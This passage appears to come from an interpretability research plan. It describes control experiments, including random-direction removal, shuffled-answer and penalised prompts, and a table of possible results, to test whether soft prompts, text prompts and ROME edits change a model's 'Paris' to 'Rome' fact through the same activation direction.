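The random control should add or subtract a random vector as long as the shift's component along $v$. Removing the shift's component along a random direction would change almost nothing, because in 4,096 dimensions that component is typically about 1/64 of the shift's length. The penalised prompts address Wang and Veitch's concern because they get the same training as the ordinary prompts.

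The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Component along $v$ | After removal | With only the component | What this would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above other cities | "Paris" | "Rome" | The prompt works mainly through $v$ |
| Clearly above other cities | "Rome" | "Rome" | $v$ is enough, but the prompt has another route as well |
| Clearly above other cities | "Paris" | "Paris" | The prompt needs $v$ together with some other part of its shift |
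| Clearly above other cities | "Rome" | "Paris" | The alignment is a by-product |
| No higher than other cities | "Rome" | "Paris" | The prompt uses another route, or joins the route of $v$ in a later layer |

These readings assume that random vectors of equal length don't have the same effects. If the shuffled-answer prompts align with $v$ as strongly as the ordinary prompts do, the alignment comes from the questions and city names in training, regardless of how the removal test affects the ordinary prompts. If the penalised prompts edit the fact as well as the ordinary prompts do, a prompt edit doesn't require $v$, although the ordinary prompts may still use it.

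Results for the text prompt and the ROME edit would show how much of their mechanism they share with the soft prompt. If all three methods passed both tests at "Tower" in the middle layers, this would be good evidence that they change the same internal variable. If they resembled each other only at "of" in the late layers, the fact that they produce the same answer would be enough to explain the resemblance.

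The test also needs the Louvre question. If the prompt edits only the tower, the shift it causes should have a small component along $v$ at "Louvre". If that component is as large as it is for the tower and the model still answers "Paris", then $v$ alone cannot explain the answer "Rome", and something else in the shift must distinguish the two landmarks.
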